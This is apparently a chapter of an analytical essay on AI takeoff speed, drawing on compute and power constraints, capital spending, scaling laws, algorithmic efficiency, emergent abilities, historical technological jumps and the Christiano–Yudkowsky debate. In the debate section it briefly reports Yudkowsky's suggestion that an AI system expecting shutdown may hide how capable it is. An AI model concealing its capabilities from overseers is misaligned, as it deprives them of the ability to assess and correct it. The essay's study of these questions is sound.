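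### Electricity, memory and chip factories

Developers will probably run short of electricity and chips before they reach any of these limits. In August 2024, Epoch AI estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow in 2030. For comparison, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Constraint | Largest training run in 2030 (operations) | Compared with GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
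| Power at a single site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 500 to 15,000× |
| Power at several linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 1,000 to 100,000× |
| Chip production | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ | 5,000 to 250,000× |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² | 3,000 to 10 million× |
| Delays within the computation | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² | 150,000 to 5 million× |

The delays arise because each training step has to finish before the next one begins. Developers can process more data in each step, but beyond a certain point this helps little. Considering all the constraints, Epoch AI concluded that a run of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would be feasible, and that power would run short first, followed by chips. That run would be 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, about the same increase as from GPT-2, a crude text generator, to GPT-4.

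The 2030 run's power needs can be estimated from those of an earlier model. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with 4 × 10²⁵ operations on 16,000 H100s. Each chip needed 1,700 watts, including cooling and other equipment, for a total of 27 megawatts. The 2030 run would use 5,000 times as many operations. Epoch AI expected chips to be four times as efficient by then, lower-precision arithmetic to double that efficiency, and training to last three times as long. Together, these changes would cut the power needed by a factor of 24, so the run would draw about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or roughly 6 gigawatts. A later forecast by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute gave a range of 4 to 16 gigawatts.

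The United States generated 477 gigawatts on average in 2023, so it could supply 6 gigawatts, but delivering that much to one developer in time would be difficult. Epoch AI thought that companies could add large amounts of gas or solar power within three to five years of deciding to, and that powering the chips would cost about 40 percent as much as the chips. A shortage of electricity is therefore more likely to delay growth than to end it, at least at first. But the power used to train the largest models has more than doubled every year. If it kept doubling every year after 2030, a single training run would need as much power by about 2036 as the whole country generated in 2023.

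AI chip production depends on memory and packaging as well as the factories that print transistors. An AI processor constantly reads numbers from memory, so manufacturers put stacks of very fast memory chips right beside it in the same package. In 2024, the supply of this high-bandwidth memory and packaging limited production. Epoch AI nevertheless expected enough capacity by 2030 to devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to training, with a range of 20 to 400 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Broadcom alone shipped Google chips equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, twice as much computing as in the quarter before.

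Epoch AI found in May 2026 that demand for running AI models seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to run them. Individual developers can outgrow the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing in 2025, so they could increase their combined computing three- to fivefold this way, but only once.

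### How long the money can last

In spring 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion that year on data centres, chips and other capital goods, 77 percent more than in 2025. By October the plans totalled $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Microsoft had cut its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late delivering capacity.

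World output is about $120 trillion a year. If the four companies' spending kept growing 77 percent a year, it would pass a tenth of today's world output in 2031 and all of it in 2035. If world output also grew 5 percent a year, spending would still pass a tenth of it in 2032. Even a tenth is hard to imagine, because the world's total investment, including all houses, roads and factories, is only about a quarter of its output.

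The companies' own cash is a tighter limit. In the first nine months of 2026, they spent $496.7 billion on capital goods and took in $498 billion from their operations, according to the Turkish financial report *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. Spending had risen 93 percent in a year, but operating cash only 24 percent. To keep increasing spending at that rate, they would have to borrow heavily or sell shares. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* cites a Bank of America estimate that the largest data-centre operators could spend up to $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short of cash. If the estimate covers only the same four companies, spending that much would mean growth of about 60 percent, slower than in 2026.

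If spending on chips grows 77 percent a year and chips deliver 49 percent more computing per dollar each year, companies buy roughly 2.6 times as much computing each year as the year before. This is close to the 2.5-fold annual growth Epoch AI measured in the capacity of newly sold AI chips. If spending grew only as fast as operating cash did, at 24 percent a year, the factor would fall to about 1.85. New capacity would still grow exponentially, but it would take more than thirteen months to double instead of about nine.

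Spending on computing could continue to grow much faster than the present economy if AI made the economy itself grow rapidly, because a tenth of world output would then be a much larger sum. But relying on that growth to pay for the computing assumes that AI has already become extremely productive.

### What a slowdown would do to AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimated how slower growth in computing would affect AI ability. They measured ability by time horizon, a metric from the AI testing organization METR. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. Time horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025.

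In their model, the time horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also use computing. If *S* is algorithmic efficiency and *E* is the computing spent on experiments, then:

d*S*/d*t* ∝ *S*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ reflects how much extra experiments help. Dividing both sides by *S* gives the percentage growth of *S*, which is proportional to *E*^λ / *S*^β. This growth rate stays constant only if *E*^λ and *S*^β grow at the same rate, so in the long run *S* grows λ/β times as fast as *E*. In this model, algorithmic progress therefore slows when experimental computing grows more slowly. If experimental computing stopped growing, algorithms would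 still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year.

Since computing and the time horizon both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, the researchers infer that their growth rates are proportional. Halving the growth rate of computing would then halve that of the time horizon. In the example above, where annual growth in computing falls from 2.6-fold to 1.85-fold, the time horizon would double about every eleven months instead of every seven.

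In OpenAI's own spending forecasts, the growth of computing slows after about 2028. With those forecasts, the model projects that AI would complete month-long tasks half the time in 2033 instead of 2029. An 80 percent success rate would come seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Harder goals are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

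The evidence for the model is limited. The researchers compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members shared the same algorithms. The time horizon rose with training compute in roughly the same way in both families, but it levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this decisive. Ord says that time horizons may have been growing faster than exponentially, and that if this happened while computing grew at a steady rate, something else must have contributed.

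The model also assumes that computing, not researchers, limits algorithmic progress. This excludes the possibility that AI systems could replace human researchers and cause an explosion through better software alone. The forecast therefore shows how much a slowdown in computing would matter without such an explosion, and is not evidence against one.

No slowdown had appeared at the leading developers by late 2026. Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic's spending on computing was growing 4-fold a year and OpenAI's 3-fold.

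### Before or after machines pass us

Exponential growth cannot last forever, as the gradualist says, but Chalmers pointed out that it only has to last until machines are superintelligent. Even the lowest physical ceiling leaves a lot of room. Suppose that engineers never find a replacement for CMOS, and that a single developer eventually gets a tenth of present US electricity, about 48 gigawatts. With the same allowance for cooling and other equipment as for an H100 today, chips at the efficiency ceiling could perform about 6 × 10²⁴ operations per second. Even at half that speed, a nine-month training run could use several million times as much computing as GPT-4's. That is enough for another increase as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, and then a further several-hundredfold increase.

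The nearer limits support the gradualist's case more, because their timing can be estimated. Spending cannot keep growing at the 2026 rate much past 2030 unless AI has transformed the economy by then. Once spending growth slowed, computing would grow at closer to the pace of chip technology, and people would have more time to see what was coming, if machines were not already far above the human level.

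Ord lists several other things that could stop growth, including the limits of present algorithms, a lack of suitable training data, and flaws in the AI that started the process. Any of these might hold machines back even while computing was still plentiful. To show that machines won't far surpass us, and not just that growth must eventually end, the gradualist has to show that one of these limits will hold them back, or that millions of times more computing would increase their ability only modestly.

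## How much ability extra computing buys

Whether millions of times more computing would matter depends on how much better it would make machines at their tasks. The longest records come from narrow tasks, where researchers can measure both the computing and the result. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) collects such records for chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration.

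For each task, the researchers plotted performance against the logarithm of computing power and fitted a straight line. A straight line here means that every tenfold increase in computing power adds the same amount of performance, so computing power has to grow exponentially for performance to grow linearly.

| Task | Gain from ten times more computing | Variation explained by computing | Data points |
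|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | Average error falls by a third of a degree Fahrenheit | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% | 5 |
| Offshore oil exploration (BP) | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

The line fits the weather record well. The US weather agency's computing power grew roughly a hundred-million-fold between 1972 and 2017. If each tenfold increase cuts the average error of three-day forecasts by a third of a degree, the error should have fallen by 2.7 degrees. It actually fell by 2.8 degrees, from 5.8 to 3.0.

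If a chess player has ten possible moves at each turn, a program has to consider 10,000 sequences to look four moves ahead and a million to look six ahead. A hundred times more computing therefore lets the program look two moves further ahead. Similarly, a weather model twice as fine in all three dimensions needs eight times as much computing.

Some of the five results are much weaker than others. The protein line rests on five data points. The oil line uses only BP, because the researchers had too little data on two other companies and did not trust the data on a third. They also assumed a steady decline in BP's success rate as the easy wells ran out. Taken literally, their figures mean that between 1999 and 2020 computing raised the success rate by about 230 percentage points and harder geology lowered it by about 290. That is hard to believe, because the rate has to stay between 0 and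 100.

A more general problem is that algorithms improved over the same decades as computers, so the lines attribute to computing some gains that came from better programming. In chess, the fit attributes all but 12 percent of the variation to computing. But Thompson and colleagues also cite a study finding that a modern chess program could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 PC, while IBM's Deep Blue needed a supercomputer to do so.

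Thorstad uses the five tasks as evidence against an intelligence explosion. Harris (2024), summarizing Thorstad's paper, notes that the number of transistors on the best chips rose about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent, but the evidence suggests that intelligence grows much more slowly than hardware.

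### Scaling laws

Language models can attempt almost any task that people can put into words, so they are a better test of general ability than chess programs. Developers measure a model's error by its loss. Given a text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gives probability *p* to the token that actually comes next, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. The model's loss is the average over many tokens.

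In 2020, researchers at OpenAI found that loss falls smoothly as training compute rises, a relationship now known as a scaling law:

*L* = *a* × *C*^(−0.05)

Here *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute and *a* is a constant. This is a power law, so multiplying *C* by a given factor multiplies *L* by a fixed factor, whatever the starting value of *C*. To halve the loss, a developer has to multiply *C* by a number *m* such that *m*^(−0.05) = 1/2, which gives *m* = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million. Ord's essay *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025) points out that computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the resources it needed grew this steeply.

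The 2020 formula has mostly been superseded. It implies that enough computing would bring the loss down to zero, but nobody can predict text perfectly, so later researchers subtracted a floor and fitted a power law to the part of the loss that can be reduced. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) reports an exponent of 0.093 from its own small experiments and cites 0.154 for DeepMind's influential *Chinchilla* study of 2022. Halving the reducible part takes about 1,700 times more computing with the first exponent and about 90 times more with the second, instead of a million. The studies used different data and divided text into tokens differently, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but they show how much the computing required depends on small differences in the exponent.

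A small improvement in loss can also make a big difference to users. GPT-3 used about 70 times as much training compute as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. By the 2020 formula, each increase would lower the loss by only 19 percent, yet each model was obviously much better than the last. Ord argues that developers could reasonably accept these poor returns, because the benefits of a sufficiently capable model might be worth far more than even a very expensive training run.

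### Reasoning models

The first scaling laws covered only the computing used to train a model to predict text. With o1, released in 2024, OpenAI used computing in two more ways. It trained the model to reason step by step by rewarding correct answers, and it let the model write out long chains of reasoning before answering a question. A developer can therefore improve a model's ability by using more computing for this training or for answering questions.

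Training a model to reason and giving it more computing when it answers both have diminishing returns. OpenAI's charts show this for o1's accuracy on a mathematics competition for strong high-school students. For each kind of computing, every tenfold increase added a roughly constant number of percentage points. A hundred times more computing at answer time raised accuracy from about 20 to 80 percent, and a hundred times more for reasoning training raised it from about 33 to 66 percent.

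At first, reasoning training used so little computing that developers could multiply it many times over without noticeably increasing the total. Epoch AI reports that the early reasoning models still gained about as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. But by July 2025, xAI said that it had used about as much computing for Grok 4's reasoning training as for the rest of its training. At that ratio, ten times as much reasoning training makes the whole run use 5.5 times as much computing.

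Computing at answer time is different because the developer or user has to pay for it with every question. A model also no longer has one fixed level of ability, since it may fail at a problem when it runs for a minute but solve it when it runs for a day.

By 2026, the original scaling laws described only part of how extra computing improved ability. Developers publish so little about how much computing reasoning training uses that outsiders cannot fit a reliable law to it. Ord notes that much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off on problems where it can't.

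### Diminishing returns on which scale?

Whether exponential growth in computing produces only linear gains depends on how the gains are measured. For example, when a player's Elo rating grows linearly, its odds of winning against a fixed opponent grow exponentially. Ord treats those odds as the ratio of the two players' strengths, which makes strength the more basic measure and Elo its logarithm.

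In the figures from Thompson and colleagues, ten times more computing gives a program a 242-point gain, which multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by 10^(242/400), or about four. Measured by these odds, strength grows roughly as computing to the power 0.6, so returns still diminish, but far less severely than when strength is measured in points. If strength is instead measured by the odds of winning two games in a row rather than losing both, ten times more computing multiplies it by about sixteen, so returns increase.

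The loss of a language model is also a logarithm. When the loss falls from 6 to 3, the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token rises about twentyfold, from 0.25 percent to 5 percent. The probability of getting a whole ten-token passage right rises about ten-trillion-fold. Under the 2020 formula, a million times more computing produces all of these improvements, because they are different measures of the same change.

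Diminishing returns are still meaningful. The next 242 Elo points do require ten times more computing. Degrees are also a natural unit for forecast error, because a farmer worried about frost cares about the temperature, not its logarithm. For tasks like forecasting, the gradualist can fairly say that each further improvement takes more computing than the last.

But it is much harder to draw a conclusion about intelligence in general from this. There is no scale of intelligence on which a doubling has an agreed meaning, so we cannot use Thorstad's comparison with a 33-million-fold increase in transistors to measure how far intelligence has lagged behind. In a contest, the odds of winning are arguably more relevant, and steady gains in Elo can lead to an overwhelming advantage. The Go program AlphaGo Zero reached a rating of 5,135, compared with about 3,800 for the best human player, which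 implies odds of more than 2,000 to 1 in the program's favor.

### Doing more with the same computing

Effective compute grows faster than training compute because developers also improve the algorithmic efficiency of their software. For example, if a new method reaches the same level of ability with a third of the training compute, algorithmic efficiency has tripled.

The usual way to estimate the yearly gain is to find models of similar ability and see how quickly the training compute behind them falls. Another way is to fit a statistical model to the training compute, release dates and test results of many AI models. The estimates collected by Epoch AI vary widely:

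| Estimate | Efficiency gain per year | Uncertainty range | Gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) | 3× | 1.5–64× | 243× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3× | 2–40× | 243× |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) | 6× | 2–50× | 7,800× |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | 10× | 2–50× | 100,000× |
| Aaron Scher | 20× | 2–200× | 3.2 million× |

The last two ranges are 80 percent intervals and the others are 95 percent intervals. The newsletter's figure is its writer's best guess after reviewing the other estimates and their flaws.

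Much of the disagreement comes from poor data. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and tests become too easy before researchers can follow them for many years. Relying on a single comparison can then give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. If that happened every month, efficiency would grow more than 200-million-fold a year. GPT-5's developer probably just had better software than Grok 4's at the time. Statistical models can be misleading for the same reason if they assume that all developers have equally good software at any given date.

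Still, efficiency is very likely growing several-fold a year. OpenAI's small gpt-oss-20b model used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI infers from this and similar comparisons that efficiency grows two- to fivefold a year. That supports the lower estimates in the table more than the higher ones, though it covers only one test.

AI systems now do part of the work of improving AI. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates that this feedback is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating by itself.

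Effective compute is an incomplete measure of ability even when researchers estimate it correctly. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes how much work AI can do with a unit of computing from the range of tasks it can do at all. Greater efficiency lets a developer run more copies of a model, but if the model is mediocre, perhaps no number of copies could together replace an outstanding AI researcher. The same may be true of first-year computer science students.

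### Gains that appear only at large scale

A tenfold efficiency gain every year is hard to reconcile with how little the software seems to have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be about a million times more efficient. Yet both are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017, and their designs are broadly similar.

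Gundlach and colleagues tested where the gains came from by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern transformer and measuring how much more computing it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements reduced the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Their effects also overlapped, so a set of changes whose separate effects implied a 21.7-fold reduction produced only a 7.9-fold reduction together.

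The researchers then compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs, the type of network that most language models used before 2017. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of computing. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one.

Suppose the reducible loss falls with computing *C* as *C*^(−*p*) for the old design and *C*^(−*q*) for the new one, with *q* greater than *p*. The old design then needs computing proportional to *C*^(*q*/*p*) to match the new one. The new design therefore reduces the computing needed by a factor proportional to *C*^(*q*/*p* − 1), which grows as developers use more computing, even if nobody has another idea.

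Gundlach and colleagues extrapolate to the training runs of 2023 and estimate that switching from LSTMs to transformers cut the computing needed by a factor of 352. The Chinchilla study's finding that developers should increase the amount of training text as fast as the size of the model cut it by a further factor of 3.7. Both savings depend on scale. All the other improvements they counted saved a factor of only 2.6. The combined saving is a factor of about 3,360, and the two improvements that depend on scale account for 88 percent of it, measured in doublings.

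*Algorithmic progress in language models* attributed only about a fifth of the gains to the transformer, but noted that this estimate could be too low if the transformer also made it easier to use more computing.

If Gundlach and colleagues are right, much apparent software progress is a delayed benefit of hardware and spending. They calculate that a modern transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows by about 63 percent a year because developers use about four times more computing each year. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer does not grow. Someone who measures progress from an old starting point can report rapid software gains even when nobody is inventing anything.

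Slower growth in computing would then also slow the gains from software. It could make new ideas harder to find, because a method that works only at large scale may look useless in a small experiment. This would seriously hinder an explosion that relied on better software alone.

The evidence is suggestive at best. Epoch AI points out that the experiments with LSTMs used fewer than 10^17 operations, whereas the 2023 estimate is for runs of about 10^22, a hundred thousand times larger. The relationship could easily change over that range. The experiments also left out reasoning training and did not test improvements in data.

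Better data could explain a large part of the gains. Developers now filter their training text carefully, and often train a small model on the output of a larger one, a method known as distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of the larger model's performance with 3 percent of its training compute. Distillation reproduces an existing ability with much less compute, but somebody has to build the larger model first, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly the best models can improve. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) similarly found that better software mattered most for models below the frontier, while progress at the frontier came mainly from training compute, which had grown nearly 5,000-fold.

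### What hardware alone predicts

Suppose spending stopped growing, software stopped improving, and only the price of computing continued to fall. At the recent rate, the computing a dollar buys would grow by 49 percent a year, or tenfold in about six years. If the trend for chess held, programs would gain about 42 Elo points a year. Under the 2020 formula, a language model's loss would fall by 2 percent a year and take 35 years to halve.

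Another way to judge the contribution of hardware is to ask how long it takes to multiply effective compute by 70, the step in training compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4:

| What improves | Growth in effective compute per year | Time for a 70-fold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Price-performance only | 1.49× | 10.7 years |
| Price-performance and spending | 5× | 2.6 years |
| Both, with software improving 3× a year | 15× | 1.6 years |
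| Both, with software improving 10× a year | 50× | 1.1 years |

From hardware growth alone, we should therefore expect slow and fairly steady progress, as the gradualist does. Most of the speed of recent progress came from spending and software. The rows are not fully independent, though, because slower growth in computing may also reduce the gains from software.

But slow progress can still take machines far beyond human ability. Chess programs played at a beginner's level in 1957 and beat the world champion forty years later. By 2021, the best program was rated 665 points above the highest rating any human had ever reached. The rate of improvement in chess did not change at the human level, and a straight-line trend in general ability would give no reason to expect a change there either.

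## Whether progress comes in jumps

Chess programs kept improving at the same pace as they passed human level. But a smooth rise in skill can produce a sudden rise in success. Suppose a task has 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A machine that gets each step right 90 percent of the time completes the task 0.5 percent of the time (0.9^50). At 99 percent per step, it completes the task 60 percent of the time (0.99^50).

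Here is the same arithmetic for a machine whose error rate halves every year:

| Year | Errors per step | Success on 10 steps | Success on 50 steps | Success on 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 35% | 0.5% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 5% | 60% | 8% | under 0.1% |
| 2 | 2.5% | 78% | 28% | under 0.1% |
| 3 | 1.25% | 88% | 53% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 0.63% | 94% | 73% | 4% |
| 5 | 0.31% | 97% | 86% | 21% |

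The machine seems useless for four years to someone who needs 500 steps done, even though someone who needs 10 sees it improve from the start. The length of task it completes half the time grows steadily throughout, doubling each time the error rate halves, from 7 steps to 14, 27, 55 and so on.

Mistakes often matter less in real work, because a worker who notices one can fix it. Researchers therefore need to measure how closely AI progress follows this pattern.

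### Emergent abilities

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues listed 137 abilities of language models that they called emergent. Small models scored at about chance and larger ones far above it, and extrapolating from the small models would not have predicted the rise. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reviews the long dispute that followed. One of its examples is three-digit addition. A model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) got 1 percent of the sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 percent, and one with 175 billion got 80 percent.

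Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the suddenness mostly came from the scoring. A sum counts as correct only if every digit is right, so it resembles a task with several steps. If the answer has four digits and the model gets each one right independently, the three accuracies correspond to 32, 53 and 95 percent per digit. That is a gain of 19 points per doubling of size between the first two models and 11 points per doubling between the last two. By this measure, progress was slowing down just as accuracy seemed to take off. (Digits are not really independent, because of carrying, so this is only a rough illustration.)

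When Schaeffer's group gave GPT-3 partial credit on arithmetic problems, its improvement looked much smoother. Small tests also miss early progress, because a model that succeeds once in 200 tries will score zero on most tests of 100 questions.

Berti and colleagues object that partial credit is no use to someone who needs the correct sum. A model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong, but it is off by 7,000. Google DeepMind accepts a version of this objection in its safety strategy, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), although it generally expects smooth progress. People usually care about the all-or-nothing result, and researchers may find the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Wei's group had also tried partial credit, and the jump remained on some tasks, such as French–English translation.

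Later studies settled part of the dispute. Sun and Wang (2025) examined 1,186 models on six broad tests and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. But Gu and colleagues (2025) found sharp transitions in a narrow skill, memorizing facts from invented biographies mixed into web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mix, a model learned almost nothing from them, even after seeing each fact thousands of times. This transition also appeared in the model's loss, a continuous measure, so all-or-nothing scoring cannot explain it.

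Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed that ability can jump in a single model even when the average across many models improves smoothly. They trained 200 to 250 small networks of each size on counting and addition, changing the random seed each time. Near the critical size, the networks split into those that had learned the task and those that had not. The share that succeeded rose smoothly with size. A developer who trains a single large model could therefore be surprised by a jump that someone who trained hundreds would have expected.

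The size of the surprises matters more for takeoff than whether they occur. The DeepMind document reports that most known cases of emergence involve rises of less than 50 percentage points, and it identifies only a few in which a model went from chance to over 90 percent. In the two it describes, training compute had grown about tenfold or more, so testing a model in between might have given some warning. Broad scores are easier to predict, but one study that extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute was still off by up to 20 points.

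A jump in many abilities at once would be more worrying, and it could have a single cause. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes the suggestion that larger models are simply better at learning from examples in the prompt and at following instructions. That improvement would raise scores on many tasks, but it is fairly predictable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

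### Jumps in older technologies

Another way to judge the chance of a jump is to look at how often other technologies have had one. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020), by the research group AI Impacts, uses historical records to find out. It measures the size of a jump, or discontinuity, by how many years early the progress arrived. Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, which is a discontinuity of 95 years.

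The group called a jump substantial if it was at least ten years and large if it was at least a hundred. It also judged whether each jump was robust, meaning a clear departure from a well-established trend. Of the 38 trends it examined, 20 had a substantial jump, 15 had a large one, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. The large robust jumps all came from ten events, including the first transatlantic telegraph, the first non-stop transatlantic flight and the first nuclear weapons.

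These proportions are higher than for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate check of 50 technologies, found 12 with big discontinuities. By its rough estimate, about a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. That would be 4 in 50, or 8 percent, and even this might be too high. Large jumps seem uncommon, but not rare enough to rule out for AI.

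Nuclear explosives are the best-known example of a jump. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that explosives took about a thousand years to improve from half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. At the old pace of one doubling every 500 years, the eleven extra doublings would have taken more than 5,000 years, and AI Impacts estimates about 7,000. But AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* found no clear improvement in explosive power per dollar, so the most dramatic jump in the collection may not be a jump when measured by cost.

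Grace suggests several reasons for the jump. Nuclear fission was a new source of energy, and it releases far more per kilogram than any chemical reaction. A chain reaction needs a critical mass of material, so there was no weak version to build first. By the time physicists realized such a weapon was possible, it was already worth a huge effort, and the United States then spent about $23 billion on it, in 2018 dollars. It is hard to say how much the money mattered. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* considers the possibility that physicists could foresee the jump and that this attracted the funding. AI has also attracted enormous spending, but that spending grew over many years and produced many useful weaker versions along the way.

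Several of the other jumps resemble the 50-step task, and they show that results can jump without a jump in the underlying technology. Aeroplanes gained speed and range gradually after 1903, but they could not compete for the transatlantic record until they could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When two pilots did so in 1919, they averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner. Intercontinental missiles cut the time to send a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes. A rocket has to go extremely fast to get that far at all, so someone who followed the progress of rockets could have predicted the jump.

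The size of a jump also depends on which curve one expects the trend to follow. The steamship *Great Eastern*, about five times as heavy as any ship before it, was some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But warships had been growing at an accelerating rate, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that reflects this.

The study included two trends in AI, and neither had a substantial jump. Between 1984 and 2018, the ratings of the best chess programs never got ten years ahead of their trend. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that many people remember as a breakthrough, was a few years ahead, though the trend before it covered only two years.

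The study also found that jumps often came with a lasting change in the rate of progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends sped up or slowed down sharply at some point, and in fourteen of those fifteen, at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace thinks this finding should be checked, but if it holds, a jump in AI would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards rather than a return to the old trend.

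### Christiano and Yudkowsky

The most detailed argument about jumps in AI took place in 2021 between Christiano, who expects gradual progress, and Yudkowsky, who expects a sudden change. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, summarizes it. Under a test Christiano had already proposed, progress counts as gradual if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. World output now grows 2.8 percent a year, which doubles it about every 25 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year requires 100 percent.

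Christiano calls this a slow takeoff, but it would be slow only compared with a fast one. The economy could meet his definition and still go from 19 to 100 percent growth within about five years. He also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, so the two men disagreed less than their argument suggests.

His main reason is that a slightly worse version of an invention is usually easier to make and almost as useful. If many people are trying to build something valuable, somebody will build the worse version first. So before any AI can transform the economy, a slightly worse AI should already have changed it considerably.

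Yudkowsky doubts that economic output would reflect steady progress in AI ability even if it were happening. Regulators may keep self-driving cars and other useful AI off the market for years, and an AI system that expects people to shut it down may hide how capable it is. Output could then stay flat while ability rises smoothly. The objection to using output as a test is fair, but it also means that a failed test would not prove that ability had jumped.

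He also rejects the idea that useful weaker versions must come first. The Wright brothers did not make a larger version of the last aeroplane that failed; they made the first that flew. In his view, the first transformative AI will come from discovering what makes a machine truly intelligent, and will not simply be an existing program with more parameters. (Yudkowsky also compares AI to nuclear technology, but Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, points out that this comparison is not about the power of the bomb. It concerns the moment when a growing pile of nuclear fuel goes from inert to highly reactive.)

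His most important example is human evolution. From rhesus monkeys to chimpanzees, the number of neurons in the brain roughly quadrupled, and not much changed. From chimpanzees to humans it roughly quadrupled again, and the result was language, mathematics and spacecraft. This second increase took about 7 million of the roughly 500 million years since the first complex animals. In the same proportions, AI research, which is about 70 years old, would go from chimpanzee level to human level in one year. The post rightly calls this comparison very forced, but it shows why the example worries people who expect gradual progress.

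Christiano admits that the example is awkward for him. He replies that evolution selected for survival and reproduction, not for skill in science or engineering. For chimpanzees, being slightly better at inventing tools made little difference to either. Large improvements in that ability may therefore have been easy, but evolution did not select for them until our ancestors reached a point where they helped with survival and reproduction. AI companies, by contrast, are looking for useful abilities all the time and will not overlook an easy tenfold improvement.

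Yudkowsky replied that natural selection did not train humans for science either. It favoured people who could make hand axes and outwit each other, and their brains turned out to be general enough to design nuclear power plants. He accepts that progress should look somewhat different when developers aim directly for general ability. But he sees no reason to assume that a system with most of human generality, and a modest share of human impact, must come first.

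The DeepMind document gives a more concrete reason to agree with Christiano. When thousands of researchers work on a technology, they divide it into many smaller problems. If the parts depend on each other, then after a breakthrough in one, another soon limits overall progress. If the parts can substitute for each other, their separate gains tend to average out. In both cases, the whole improves more smoothly than its parts. The document acknowledges that this argument is weakest when someone finds a completely different approach, because the old list of problems no longer applies.

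People can also easily overestimate how thoroughly companies search for improvements. Companies barely used reasoning training until 2024, although it was the kind of easy gain Christiano did not expect them to leave unused. But the gain was equivalent to perhaps a year or two of growth in training compute, far smaller than the difference between a chimpanzee and a human.

### Hardware overhang

Computing could produce a jump, as evolution did, if the right software arrived late. Suppose that AI is mainly a software problem, as the Singularity Institute suspected, and that the crucial idea is still missing. Meanwhile, the amount of computing a dollar buys grows by 49 percent a year, which makes it 2,900 times as large after twenty years. When somebody has the idea, they can immediately run it on far more computing than it needs. People call this surplus a hardware overhang, and it produces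 a larger jump if the software takes longer to arrive.

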